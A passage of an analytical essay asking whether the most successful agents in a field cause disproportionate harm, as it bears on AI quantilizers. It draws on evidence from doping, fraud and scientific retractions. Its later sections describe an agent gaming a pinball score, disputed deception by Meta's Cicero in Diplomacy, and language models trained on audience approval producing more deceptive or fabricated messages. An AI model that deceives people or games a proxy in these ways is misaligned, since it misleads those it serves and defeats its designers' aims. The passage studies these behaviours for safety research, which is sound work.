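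In the first formula, the firm's own higher productivity accounts for only 3.5 percentage points of its 13.6-point return. The other 10.1 points, about three quarters, come from business it takes from competitors. So research is strongly positive-sum for society, but on these estimates firms profit from it mostly at each other's expense. The exact split is uncertain because it depends on the assumed half and because the calculation treats all firms as alike.

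Losing business to a competitor's better product doesn't count as harm here. But a firm that profits mainly by taking customers from others has much the same motive for sabotage as a worker competing for a promotion. This weakens the theoretical case for expecting little harm in innovation, because that case depends on one person's success not reducing another's.

Bloom and colleagues also found that research by smaller firms benefits society less than research by larger firms, because smaller firms tend to work in technological niches where fewer others can use the results. This suggests that the benefits of innovation don't disappear as firms get larger. The comparison doesn't measure harm, though, and a large firm can share a lot of useful knowledge while deceiving its customers.

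The most profitable innovations may be harmful even if innovations benefit the public on average. Among a hundred inventions that together do a great deal of good, the one that earns the most may do serious damage, and a quantilizer with a small enough *q* would pick that one.

### A profitable painkiller

OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, is a well-documented example of a new and very profitable product that harmed many people. The US Supreme Court recounted the drug's history in its 2024 ruling on the company's bankruptcy, *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to a federal felony for misbranding OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. Over the next decade the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, withdrew about $11 billion from it. In 2020 Purdue itself pleaded guilty to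 three more federal felonies, two of them involving illegal kickbacks.

The Court also reported that prescription opioid overdoses killed about 247,000 people in the United States between 1999 and 2019. It cited a government estimate that the opioid epidemic costs the country between 53 and 72 billion dollars a year. Other companies also sold opioids, and many patients benefited from them, so Purdue's marketing explains only part of this harm. But if the marketing caused even a tenth of the lower estimate, its cost to the public over two years would be about as much as the family withdrew in ten.

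Measures of output can miss the harm that top innovators cause. Sales of OxyContin, for example, added to recorded output like sales of any other drug, and patients and insurers paid for it voluntarily. One case can't show how common such harm is.

### Sorting billionaires by the source of their wealth

In *The Origins of the Superrich*, Freund and Oliver (2016) used *Forbes* magazine's lists of billionaires to separate inherited fortunes from self-made ones. They sorted self-made billionaires into company founders, executives, people in finance and people with political connections. Just over half of European billionaires had inherited their fortunes, compared with about a third of American ones.

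This approach has the advantage of looking at individuals. But the categories describe a person's role, such as company founder, and not whether the company cheated its customers. Political connections are also easier to hide in some countries than in others.

*The Economist*'s crony-capitalism index instead classifies whole industries. It counts a billionaire's wealth as crony wealth if it comes from an industry where people often get rich through dealings with the state, such as mining, banking, construction, defense or casinos. According to the 2023 edition, crony wealth grew over 25 years from $315 billion, about 1% of world GDP, to $3 trillion, almost 3%.

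The method is easy to apply across countries, but it puts an honest builder in the crony group and leaves out a software founder who breaks competition law. Pharmaceuticals aren't on the list either, so the index would count money made from OxyContin as free of cronyism.

The anti-poverty charity Oxfam estimated a much larger share in *Takers Not Makers* (2025). It attributed 60% of billionaire wealth to inheritance (36%), monopoly power (18%) or cronyism (6%). But inheriting money doesn't harm anyone in the sense used here, and it doesn't show how the original owner got rich. If we leave out inherited wealth, monopoly and cronyism account for 24 of the remaining 64 percentage points, or about 38%.

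Even that figure is hard to interpret. A firm can dominate a market simply by making a better product, while some of the 40% of wealth outside Oxfam's three categories may come from fraud or pollution.

Estimates like these depend heavily on which industries people consider suspect, so they can change even when nobody's behavior does. In a hypothetical country, billionaires have made 100 billion dollars from mining and construction, 200 billion from banking, 400 billion from software and 300 billion from shops. If only mining and construction count as harmful, 10% of the wealth comes from harmful sources. Adding banking raises this to 30%, and adding software, on the grounds that a few companies dominate it, raises it to 70%.

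Classifying whole industries also makes it impossible to measure how harm is concentrated within them. If all mining wealth is harmful by definition, the owner of a small quarry gets the same label as a mining billionaire, and the concentration ratio within mining is 1 regardless of what either of them did. Measuring the ratio requires comparing the most successful people with others in the same field, using evidence about what each person did.

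### Rule-breaking teenagers who became business owners

Levine and Rubinstein (2016), in *Smart and Illicit*, made a comparison closer to this one. They used an American survey that had followed 12,686 people since 1979, when they were 15 to 22. In 1980 participants answered 20 questions about whether they had, for example, damaged property, shoplifted, used drugs, gambled, robbed someone or been in trouble with the police. Levine and Rubinstein used the number of yes answers as an index of illicit activity.

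They then looked at who later went into business. They counted as entrepreneurs only those who incorporated their businesses, because incorporation limits the owner's losses and so is most useful for large, risky ventures. These owners had 23 employees on average in their first year of full-time ownership. Self-employed people who hadn't incorporated had two on average, and many were carpenters, truck drivers or mechanics.

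People who went on to own incorporated businesses had broken more rules when they were young than people who became employees. They scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on the index and were twice as likely to say they had taken something by force. The difference on the index is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen owner would score higher than a randomly chosen employee about 56% of the time.

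Rule-breaking also went with higher earnings among the owners. For this part of the study, Levine and Rubinstein looked at white men who worked full time. They called men "smart and illicit" if they scored in the top half on an aptitude test and above average on the index. When these men moved from a salaried job to running an incorporated business, their median earnings rose by almost $7,000 a year, or 12% of what similar men earned as employees. The other men's rose by $716.

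Many of the other men had low test scores, so the gap could partly reflect ability. But Levine and Rubinstein also compared men whose scores were all in the top quarter. Among these men, those who had broken more rules gained a lot by starting an incorporated business while those who had broken fewer gained nothing, a difference that is harder to explain by ability alone.

The study is still only weak evidence that harm is concentrated among top entrepreneurs. The index measures what people did when they were young, and someone who shoplifted at 16 may run an honest company at 40. It also gives gambling the same weight as robbery. A willingness to ignore convention might be what helps in business, and many people have that without harming anyone. The figures are medians, so they describe the middle of each group and could miss whatever is different about the richest 1%.

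Breaking rules wasn't associated with success in every kind of business. When smart and illicit men became self-employed without incorporating, their hourly earnings fell more than those of other men who did the same. Levine and Rubinstein also stress that people chose whether to start a business, so the results don't show how others would fare if they started one.

### Fraud in venture-backed start-ups

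Records of fraud measure harm more directly. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) collects fraud cases at 614 American start-ups funded by venture capitalists, who invest in many young companies hoping that a few will become extremely valuable. A later revision covers 654.

Private companies publish little about themselves, so many start-up frauds may never be discovered. For a fairer comparison, Dyck and colleagues studied firms that had recently sold shares to the public, where fraud is easier to detect. Among these, firms with venture capital were 54% more likely to face fraud charges than comparable firms without it. Nominal News, an economics newsletter, reports that about 8% of newly listed firms faced a fraud lawsuit, compared with 12% to 13% of those with venture capital. *Venture Fraud* (2025), an earlier draft, reports that the gap was widest after 2010, when investors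 were starting to give founders more favorable terms.

*Venture Capital Has a Fraud Problem*, a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, suggests that the way founders are paid is part of the reason for fraud in venture capital. Many founders gain enormously if the company succeeds and lose little if it fails. Suppose investors have a right to the first $100 million when a company is sold, and the founder gets 20% of anything above that. If the company sells for $50 million, the founder gets nothing.

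The founder could invent customers, raise more money and try to grow. Suppose this has a 5% chance of making the company worth 500 million dollars and otherwise leaves it worthless. On average, it halves the company's value, from 50 million dollars to 25 million. But the founder now has a 5% chance of 80 million dollars, which is worth 4 million on average. The founder therefore gains from the fraud unless the likely punishment outweighs that 4 million.

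Founders who commit fraud may be punished only mildly. Dyck and colleagues found that these founders go on to start new companies with venture capital, apparently without penalty.

Dyck and colleagues report that start-ups whose founders control the board are 88% more likely to be involved in fraud. The University of St. Gallen's *A fish rots from the head down*, a summary of research on start-up fraud, gives a possible reason. Even a start-up with few layers of management may leave most information and decisions with its founder, so directors who rely on the founder's figures have no independent way to check them.

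Dyck and colleagues found that these features of a company predict fraud better than the founder's personal traits do. This seems to conflict with the idea that successful founders are natural rule-breakers, though Levine and Rubinstein measured earnings and youthful behavior, not fraud. It also suggests that a good deal of harm can occur in a positive-sum field if the people in charge take risks with other people's money and nobody checks on them.

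The 54% figure compares firms with different sources of money, so it isn't a concentration ratio. But the same research allows a rough comparison between the most successful venture-backed start-ups and the rest. According to Nominal News, Dyck and colleagues looked at 78,852 venture-backed firms, so about 0.8% of them had a known case of fraud. Among the few that reached the stock market, the figure was 12% to 13%. This would give a concentration ratio of about 16.

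Most of that difference could arise because fraud is easier to detect in listed companies. They must publish audited accounts, and their shareholders often sue when the share price falls, sometimes without good grounds. If fraud were equally common in all venture-backed start-ups, and about one case in sixteen came to light across the whole group, the figures would look the same. The true ratio could even be below 1. Founders have the most reason to invent customers when their companies are failing, and most failing companies never reach the stock market.

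## Harm among winners in sport, war, science and organisations

The most successful athletes, like the most successful start-ups, get the closest scrutiny, so it is hard to tell whether they cheat more than the rest. But anonymous surveys of whole fields of athletes give some idea of how much the others cheat.

### The Tour de France podium

Lance Armstrong came first in every Tour de France from 1999 to 2005. In 2012 the US Anti-Doping Agency published its evidence that he and his team had used banned drugs and blood transfusions. According to the report's introduction, cited by the Irish sports site The42, 20 of the 21 podium finishers in those years had direct links to likely doping. These links were admissions, sanctions, public investigations and blood tests over cycling's limit for hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. Riders raised their hematocrit with transfusions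 or the hormone EPO so that their blood carried more oxygen.

The figure counts 21 podium places, which only nine men filled. USADA's *Tour de France Top Overall Three Finishers Noting Anti-Doping Rule Violations* shows that the evidence against them varies in strength. Alex Zülle admitted using EPO, and a 1998 test put his hematocrit at 52.3%, above the 50% limit. Joseba Beloki is listed because of a 2006 Spanish investigation, but Spanish courts reportedly cleared him of any wrongdoing in that case. He finished on the podium three times, so leaving him out lowers the count to 17 of 21, or 81%.

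Over the longer period from 1996 to 2010, USADA counted 36 of 45 podium finishers with links to doping, so 16 of the 24 outside Armstrong's winning years, or two thirds, had such links.

There is no similar count for the other riders, who numbered more than 150 each year. The best evidence about them comes from Armstrong's own team. According to the cycling blog Inner Ring's *USADA Armstrong Report* (2012), every American who rode the Tour for the team in those seven years had confessed, except Armstrong and one other. Many of them were there to help Armstrong and finished far from the podium. But investigators put more pressure on this team than on any other, so riders on rival teams may have doped less or may just not have been exposed.

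If 20 of 21 podium finishers did dope, the concentration ratio depends on how many of the whole field did.

| Share of the whole field that doped | Concentration ratio for the podium |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 4.8 |

If nearly everyone doped, the harm level is very high and the ratio is close to 1, as in the promotion contest where both workers sabotage equally. Changing *q* would then hardly affect how often a quantilizer doped.

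The ratio also depends on whom the winners are compared with. Young cyclists who refused drugs may never have got a professional contract. In that case, doping could be equally common among the Tour's winners and losers, but much more common among Tour riders than among everyone who hoped to ride in it.

### Asking a whole field of athletes

In 2011 researchers surveyed athletes about doping at the world athletics championships in Daegu, South Korea. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If that person was born between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether the birthday fell in the first half of the year. Otherwise the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew which question they were answering, so a "yes" did not identify them as having doped.

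About a third of athletes should get the birthday question, and half of those should say yes. So

share answering yes = 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × share who doped.

If 46% of the athletes say yes, about 44% of them must have doped. The published estimate was 43.6%. After allowing for random or dishonest answers, the researchers concluded that the true figure was at least 30%. Official drug tests at the same event were positive for only 0.5% of athletes, according to the review article *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

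Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, reported a much lower estimate from the same championships. The athletes also saw a list of five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. This gave a doping rate of 21.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 33%. Petróczi and colleagues note that most surveys of elite athletes put the rate between 0 and 25%, and that many athletes don't follow the instructions in surveys of this kind. About a third of the athletes in the Daegu count apparently didn't follow them.

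Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) reply in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that the counting method fails a simple check. At the Pan-Arab Games later in 2011, it implied that only 8.6% of athletes took dietary supplements, whereas other research puts the figure at about 70%. Athletes had to add up the true statements in their heads and may have lost count. If the analysis allows for this, the counting data imply at least 37% of the athletes in Daegu had doped. The supplement result makes the lower estimate hard to accept, although it doesn't prove the higher one is right.

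If 43.6% of the field doped, the doping rate among medalists could be at most 2.3 times the field's rate, even if every medalist doped. The limit rises to 4.7 times if 21.2% of the field doped. The surveys can't narrow this further because they kept answers secret to encourage honesty, so the answers can't be matched to medals.

Ulrich and colleagues suggest that other surveys find less doping because they cover national and regional events, which are less competitive. Doping would then be concentrated among the best athletes in a wider ranking. But the two survey methods gave opposite results on whether doping was more common at the more selective event. Compared with the world championships, the rate at the Pan-Arab Games, a regional event, was higher by Ulrich and colleagues' method (57.1%) and lower by the counting method (10.6%). The two events also drew athletes from different countries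 and sports.

### Why closer scrutiny makes winners look worse

A 2015 leak allowed a more direct comparison of winners with other athletes. *The Sunday Times* and the German broadcaster ARD obtained 12,000 blood tests that the international athletics federation (IAAF) had taken from about 5,000 athletes between 2001 and 2012. Two experts judged that more than 800 of the athletes, or about one in seven, had suspicious results. These athletes won about a third of the endurance medals at the Olympics and world championships of those years, according to WGBH's *Review of Leaked Test Results Shows Doping Is Widespread in Track* (2015). Dividing a third by a seventh gives a concentration ratio of about 2.3.

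That is probably too high. Blood doping helps most in endurance events, and the 5,000 athletes may include many from other events. The best athletes also tend to be tested more. If each test on an athlete who dopes has a 10% chance of looking suspicious, a doper who takes two tests has a 19% chance of at least one suspicious result, and one who takes ten has a 65% chance. If medalists took ten tests and other athletes took two, doping would seem more than three times as common among medalists even if both groups doped equally often.

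Frequent testing can also make innocent athletes look guilty. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *IAAF ready to fight doping charges by media*, the experts called a result abnormal if it had less than one chance in 100 of being natural. If the tests were independent, a clean athlete tested 20 times would have up to an 18% chance of at least one abnormal result. DW's *IAAF denies negligence amid doping scandal* also cautions that abnormal results aren't proof of doping. The IAAF's president, Lamine Diack, said there was no evidence, only allegations, but a French court later convicted him of corruption for helping to cover up Russian doping cases.

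Some biases work in the other direction. Successful athletes can pay for expert help in avoiding detection. Armstrong paid one doctor, Michele Ferrari, over a million dollars. According to ProPublica's *Speed Bumps*, the vast majority of athletes with suspicious tests were never punished, so a count of official sanctions would miss most of the cases on which the 2.3 is based.

The worst mistake is to use different kinds of evidence for winners and for everyone else. If we measured doping among podium finishers from confessions and police investigations, but doping in the entire field from routine drug tests, the ratio of the two rates could be well over 100. But routine tests in Daegu caught at most about one in 40 of the athletes who had doped, even on the lower survey estimate.

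### Chess

Chess is exactly zero-sum, because the two players always share one point. But players can do very little harm at the board, since the rules list every legal move and losing to a better move doesn't count as harm. They do harm mainly by getting help from a computer or fixing the result in advance.

In a 2022 report, Chess.com estimated that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheat. It also said it had caught dozens of grandmasters, and that four of the world's top 100 players had confessed. These figures would make cheating about 30 times as common in the top 100 as among all the site's users.

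Chess.com checks prize-money games more closely than casual ones, and strong players play many more prize-money games. The world ranking also depends on games played in person, so the four players didn't get into the top 100 by cheating online. The figures show that some very successful players cheat, but not that cheating made them successful.

Cheating in person is harder because officials can search players for phones, but it can still work for a while. The grandmaster Igors Rausis climbed into the top 100 in his late fifties, when most players are getting worse. In 2019 someone photographed him with a phone in a toilet cubicle during a tournament, and he admitted cheating.

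Computers now play chess far better than any human, so a player could gain much more from cheating with one than a cyclist gains from EPO. If nobody checked, cheats might fill the top of the ranking. The low rate of cheating in a purely zero-sum game suggests that harm depends a good deal on what people can do to each other and on whether anyone checks.

### Do killers have more children?

Napoleon Chagnon, an anthropologist who lived among the Yanomamö of Venezuela and Brazil, reported in *Science* in 1988 that about 44% of men aged 25 or over had taken part in killing someone. These men had more wives than other men and about three times as many children. If the number of children is the payoff, harm was concentrated among the most successful men. Killing was so common, though, that the most successful men could have been at most about 2.3 times as likely to have killed as the average man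 in that age group.

Much of the difference was due to age, because older men have had more time both to kill someone and to have children. Among men over 40, killers still had about seven children on average and other men about four. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued that this gap has other explanations. Village headmen tend to have more wives because of their position, and many of them had also killed.

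Ferguson also pointed out that Chagnon counted only men who were still alive. Suppose half of all killers die in revenge attacks before they have any children and the rest have six each, while peaceful men have four. Among living men, killers would average six children and peaceful men four. But a young man deciding whether to join a raid could expect three children if he killed and four if he didn't. A quantilizer that forecast payoffs correctly would rank killing below peace, even though the men with the most children were killers.

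Stephen Beckerman and colleagues (2009) found the opposite of Chagnon's result among the Waorani of Ecuador, who may have had the highest murder rate of any society anthropologists have studied. More aggressive warriors had less reproductive success than milder ones. The researchers interviewed 121 elders about their families and the raids they and their relatives had taken part in, and reconstructed the histories of 95 warriors.

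Beckerman and colleagues suggest that the timing of revenge may explain the difference. The Yanomamö had longer periods of peace between raids, so a man who had killed might have years to marry and raise children. Among the Waorani, revenge came sooner and more often. The prisoner's dilemma experiments gave a similar result: extortion worked when partners put up with it but failed when they fought back.

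Both societies were violent, and in both a man could gain by killing his enemies, but the most violent men seem to have done better in one and worse in the other. Two societies are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the Yanomamö result is disputed. Still, they make it doubtful that the most successful people in an adversarial setting must be the most harmful.

### Disagreeable people at work

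Office politics is a much milder form of rivalry, but people often assume that it rewards the ruthless. The Japanese survey of hawks and doves couldn't show whether this is true, because it measured ambition after people had been promoted. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by measuring personality first. It used personality tests that people had taken as undergraduates or MBA students, and measured their power at work about 14 years later.

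The first of their two studies followed 457 people (The Psychologist), and the two together followed more than 650 (Koldas, 2020, *Who Gets Ahead in the Workplace*). Disagreeable people (those who tend to be aggressive, selfish and manipulative) had no more power than others, but extraverted people had more. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose whichever analysis gave the most interesting result.

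They also asked how aggressive and selfish each workplace was. Disagreeable people had no advantage even in what Anderson, quoted in Carrier Management (2020), called "dog-eat-dog" organizations. If harm brought greater rewards where people compete harder with each other, one would expect to see it in these organizations.

Disagreeable people were more aggressive and domineering, which helped them gain power, but they were also less generous to colleagues, which reduced their power. The two effects roughly canceled out, so ranking people by power would give a concentration ratio for disagreeableness of about 1.

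Domineering people have no more power than others, but this is only partly reassuring about a quantilizer, because a quantilizer ranks actions. If each action is a person's whole career, the habits that help and hinder gaining power come together and cancel out. If the agent instead chooses one act at a time, such as how to respond to a colleague's objection in a meeting, it could be domineering in one case and generous in another, whenever each helps it gain power. It might then dominate people more often than the average employee does.

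Disagreeableness is also only a rough measure of harm, since a manager can argue a lot without deceiving anyone, or be charming and still commit fraud. The top 1% of 650 people is six or seven people, too few to show whether those who run large organizations are unusually ruthless.

### Retractions among top scientists

Scientists compete for credit, which goes mainly to whoever publishes first, and for a limited number of jobs and grants. But their discoveries can benefit everyone, so science rewards people by rank even though its product is strongly positive-sum. A scientist who fabricates data can take a job from an honest rival and also mislead everyone who relies on the result.

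The usual evidence of misconduct is a retraction, in which a journal withdraws a published paper. Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall reported in 2011 that journals with higher impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite them) retract a larger share of their papers. This could be because the prize of publishing in a famous journal tempts people to cheat, or because more people read those journals and notice the mistakes.

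Daniele Fanelli and colleagues (2015) dealt with this by comparing the researchers who wrote 611 retracted papers with those who wrote other papers in the same journal issues. Productive and highly cited researchers were less likely than others to have written the retracted papers. So were researchers in countries where the pressure to publish is supposed to be greatest. These findings go against the common belief that such pressure is a major cause of misconduct, and suggest a concentration ratio below 1.

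Newer figures seem to contradict this. In *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) examined 217,097 scientists, nearly all of them in the most-cited 2% of their subfield. About 3.3% had at least one retracted paper, compared with 13.8% of the 1,000 with the highest citation scores.

But the most-cited scientists also publish far more papers. In the group, the median scientist without a retraction had published 160 papers, and the median scientist with one had published 270. If every paper had the same chance of retraction, and a scientist with 160 papers had a 3.3% chance of at least one, a scientist with 700 papers would have a chance of about 14%. If the top 1,000 have written that many each, their papers may be no more likely to be retracted than anyone else's.

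The two studies can therefore both be right. A prolific scientist is more likely to have at least one retraction, even if each of their papers is less likely to be retracted. For a quantilizer that writes one paper at a time, the rate per paper matters more. Ioannidis and colleagues don't give a rate for scientists outside the most-cited 2%, and they warn that many retractions are due to honest mistakes.

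A current list of leading scientists will also leave out some people whose fraud once took them to the top, because their citations fell after it was discovered. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* examined researchers with many retractions. Several were among the most-cited scientists over their whole careers, but only a minority were still among the most cited in the latest year. In earlier research mentioned in the article, a retraction cut citations to an author's other papers by about 10%, or 20% if the cause was misconduct.

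### Fraud as a business

Much scientific fraud now comes from paper mills, businesses that write fake or very poor papers and sell authorship of them. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of suspected paper-mill papers doubles every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific papers doubles every 15 years. Some of the growth may come from better detection. Zimmer (2025) reports in *The New York Times* that the known cases are a small part of the total, which could be 100 times as large.

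Richardson and colleagues found that some journal editors help to publish such papers. They identified 45 editors with suspicious records at the journal *PLOS ONE*, 0.25% of its total. These editors handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of those it later retracted, so their papers were about 23 times as likely as average to be retracted. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

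So a few people can do much of the harm without being the most successful. Nothing suggests that these 45 editors were leading scientists. Paper mill customers often need publications to keep a job or get promoted. In one survey of medical residents in southwest China, 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having others write papers for them, or writing papers for others. An older American survey found that 0.5% of early-career researchers admitted falsifying data in the previous three years, compared with 0.2% of mid-career researchers.

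The best comparison of prestigious journals with the rest comes from cancer research. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognize the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill papers, then used it to screen 2.6 million papers. It flagged just over 15% of all cancer papers in the early 2020s, and just under 12% of those published in the top tenth of journals by impact factor in 2022. If publishing in a leading journal is the payoff, this gives a concentration ratio of about 0.8.

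The model detects only similar wording. If a tenth of all papers came from paper mills, about 30% of the papers it flagged would be genuine. The ratio may also be too low, because many of the genuine papers in the training data came from elite journals such as *Cell*, and the model may have learned to treat their style as a sign that a paper is genuine. It would also miss careful fraud by a skilled scientist who writes original papers, and those papers probably have a better chance of getting into a leading journal than mass-produced fakes.

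Paper mills don't depend on rivalry between scientists. If a hospital promotes every doctor who publishes three papers, one doctor's promotion doesn't prevent another's, but each still has a reason to buy papers. Fanelli and colleagues found that retractions were more likely in countries that pay researchers in cash for each publication. Researchers paid this way have no reason to damage a colleague's work, but they can earn more by faking papers.

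## Tests on game data and language models

A computer game can record every move its players make, whereas paper mills and their customers hide what they do. Researchers can train an agent on the game records, set how selective it is, and count how often it does something its designer didn't want. They can also run a language model thousands of times under identical conditions, which they can't do with cyclists or company founders.

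### A quantilizer that plays pinball

Carey built quantilizers from human play in three simple computer games. In Video Pinball, an Atari game, a player can trap the ball between the bumpers in the upper right corner and nudge the table to keep the ball bouncing there indefinitely. Carey assumed that the designer wants a high score but dislikes this trick. The agent's goal was the on-screen score, and its true performance was that score minus a penalty for the time the ball spent between the bumpers. The base distribution came from 380 human games.

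To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the games by score, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to press the buttons those players had pressed. An imitator learned from all 380 games. A conventional agent learned to maximize its score by trial and error alone. Carey used much the same method for the other two games.

| Game | Goal the agent was given | True aim | What the conventional agent did | Quantilizers compared with the imitator |
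|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Be as far right as possible | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Lean forward | Hop forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at *q* = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Video Pinball | Score | Score without the trick | Trapped the ball | Somewhat worse |

In all three games, the quantilizers achieved the true aim better than the conventional agent. Only one quantilizer clearly beat the imitator, which is a tougher comparison because a designer worried about side effects can always choose *q* = 1.

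Carey plots the recorded pinball games but doesn't report how much more, if at all, the high scorers trapped the ball. If each quantilizer's network had faithfully copied its slice of players, the score should have risen as *q* fell, but Carey found no clear trend. We therefore can't infer how often the best players used the trick from an agent's use of it either.

Hopper is more informative about what makes quantilization work. People who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the top slice ranked by lean contained better hopping. An extreme lean makes the robot fall, but the slice contained only leans that people had used. This is the favorable case for quantilization, in which the proxy stops tracking good play only beyond the range of ordinary human behavior.

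### Why pinball didn't match the theory

In theory, pinball should have been the best of the three games for a quantilizer. Its hidden penalty can only lower performance, so the cost bound applies. There was no such guarantee in the other two games, where the hidden part could be positive or negative. Carey gives two possible reasons for the mismatch.

The bound assumes that the agent can draw from everything people might do, but Carey had only a sample. At *q* = 0.01, the top slice of 380 games contains about four. If players used the trick in one game out of ten, whatever their score, then about two thirds of the time none of those four games would involve it. The rest of the time, at least a quarter of them would.

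The network also approximates the players it copies. It chooses a button at each moment, while the bound applies to whole games. If one in every thousand of its moves is one that no person would make, it has a 63% chance of making at least one such move in a game of a thousand moves. After that, it may be in a position that none of its examples cover.

The bound limits an action's probability to 1/*q* times its human probability, so the limit is zero for anything people never do. Carey proves that an agent that gives any probability to such an action can do arbitrarily badly. A real quantilizer would have to stay very close to human behavior over long sequences of choices, or it would lose the guarantee however large *q* was.

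Nobody loses anything when a pinball player traps the ball. The trick therefore represents any act a designer dislikes, and the experiment can't show whether harm depends on payoff structure. Testing that requires a game with several players.

### Lies in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War and fight over 34 key territories, more than half of which a player needs to win outright. Everyone starts about equally strong and the larger force always wins, so nobody can get far without allies, and players spend most of their time negotiating. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) notes that their deals usually benefit both sides, but some are traps. The game is therefore zero-sum among all seven players but often positive-sum between any two of them.

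For *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded 17,289 messages from 12 games among players ranging from beginners to experts. Senders marked each message as truthful or a lie before sending it, and recipients marked whether they believed it. In the nine games for which the study gives a full count, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages, or 4.5%, as lies. That rate is low for a game famous for betrayal, but one well-timed lie can decide a game, and players need many truthful messages to make it believable.

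In the two games that Peskov and colleagues set aside for testing, recipients caught only 42 of 207 lies. That low rate may overstate how much lying helps a player. All moves become public at the end of each turn, so a player who promised support and then attacked can't hide it for long.

Some players who lied did well. In one game, the player controlling Italy persuaded England to betray its ally Germany, then attacked England. When the survivors united against Italy, Italy told each of them that it would accept a draw, then attacked Austria. Italy led on points but shared the winner's prize. In another game, Russia broke two promises in a row and was soon eliminated because nobody believed its excuses. Honesty could also fail, as when Austria sincerely tried to win over a rising Germany and lost everything.

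Peskov and colleagues don't report whether players who lied more won more often. They found that a program could predict lies slightly better if it knew how many points the sender was ahead or behind, so lying may well be related to strength. The data they released as *diplomacy data* (2020) include players' scores alongside the messages, so someone could test this directly. Twelve games with seven players each give 84 final positions, so the top sixth would contain 14. With lies at about 5% of messages, the concentration ratio for the top sixth could be anywhere from zero to six.

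The payments would complicate such a test. Players got at least 40 dollars for finishing, the winners of each game split 24 dollars, and whoever told the most successful lies got another 10 dollars. Italy's share of the winners' prize was at most 6 dollars, so it earned more from the lying prize than from its position on the board. If we ranked players by money, the lying prize would create some of the link between lying and success. It may also have encouraged lying, although nobody marked more than about a fifth of their messages as lies.

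### Cicero

Meta's AI research group built Cicero, an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with people by exchanging messages. Meta reported in 2022 that Cicero had played 40 games in an online league and finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

Cicero isn't a quantilizer, but its planning method resembles one. It starts from a model of what people would do and gives more weight to moves that lead to better results, with a penalty for straying from human play. In the basic version of this method,

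probability of a move ∝ human probability × e^(value / λ),

where a larger λ keeps the agent closer to people. A quantilizer never makes a move more than 1/q times as likely as people do. Here the increase depends on how good the move is. If one move is better than another by 3λ, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 20, so a very profitable betrayal can become much more likely than it is among people.

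Cicero's developers and critics disagree about whether it deceives people. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, the developers, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero plans moves for itself and for other players that could benefit them, and bases its conversation on those plans. They said it may later choose different moves, but it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents." Critics, including the philosopher Simon Goldstein and his co-author Peter Park, pointed to a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England and then promised to protect England.

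If Meta's account is right, Cicero reached the top tenth of players in a zero-sum game without planning to deceive anyone, so the best play needn't involve more lying than average. If the critics are right, staying close to human play didn't prevent deception, perhaps because people deceive each other in this game too. An ally who relied on a promise loses just as many territories whether the other side meant to break it or found a better move afterward. Comparing the number of broken promises in Cicero's games with the number for human players of similar strength would therefore be more useful than arguing about intentions.

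### Reward and harm in adventure games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure harm and reward together. It consists of 134 text adventures in which a player chooses what a character does next. Language models labeled the scenes for acts such as deception and violence, so researchers could compare the points an agent earned with the harm its character did.

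Pan and colleagues found that agents trained only to earn points tended to behave less ethically, while agents steered toward ethical choices usually gave up some reward. They also found that better trade-offs between reward and ethics were possible, so the highest-scoring choices weren't all harmful.

The tested models are now far out of date. A more lasting limitation is that the story writers decided which acts earn points. If a novelist thinks a ruthless courtier makes a better story than an honest one, ruthless acts will earn more points in that game. The benchmark also has one player and fixed rewards, so it can't show what happens when the same characters start competing for a fixed prize.

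### Training models on what an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how a language model changes when it learns from success with an audience. They presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The tests used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

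For each source, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each of whom chose one. El and Zou trained the first model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they had the models write messages for 1,024 new sources in each market and used GPT-4o to check these for several kinds of misbehavior.

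The table gives the share of messages that failed each check. Where there are two figures, the first is for plain training and the second for text feedback.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair or deceptive sales pitch | 0.91% | 1.43%, 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41%, 2.60% |
| Speech with numbers not in the biography | 5.70% | 6.97%, 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41%, 6.41% |
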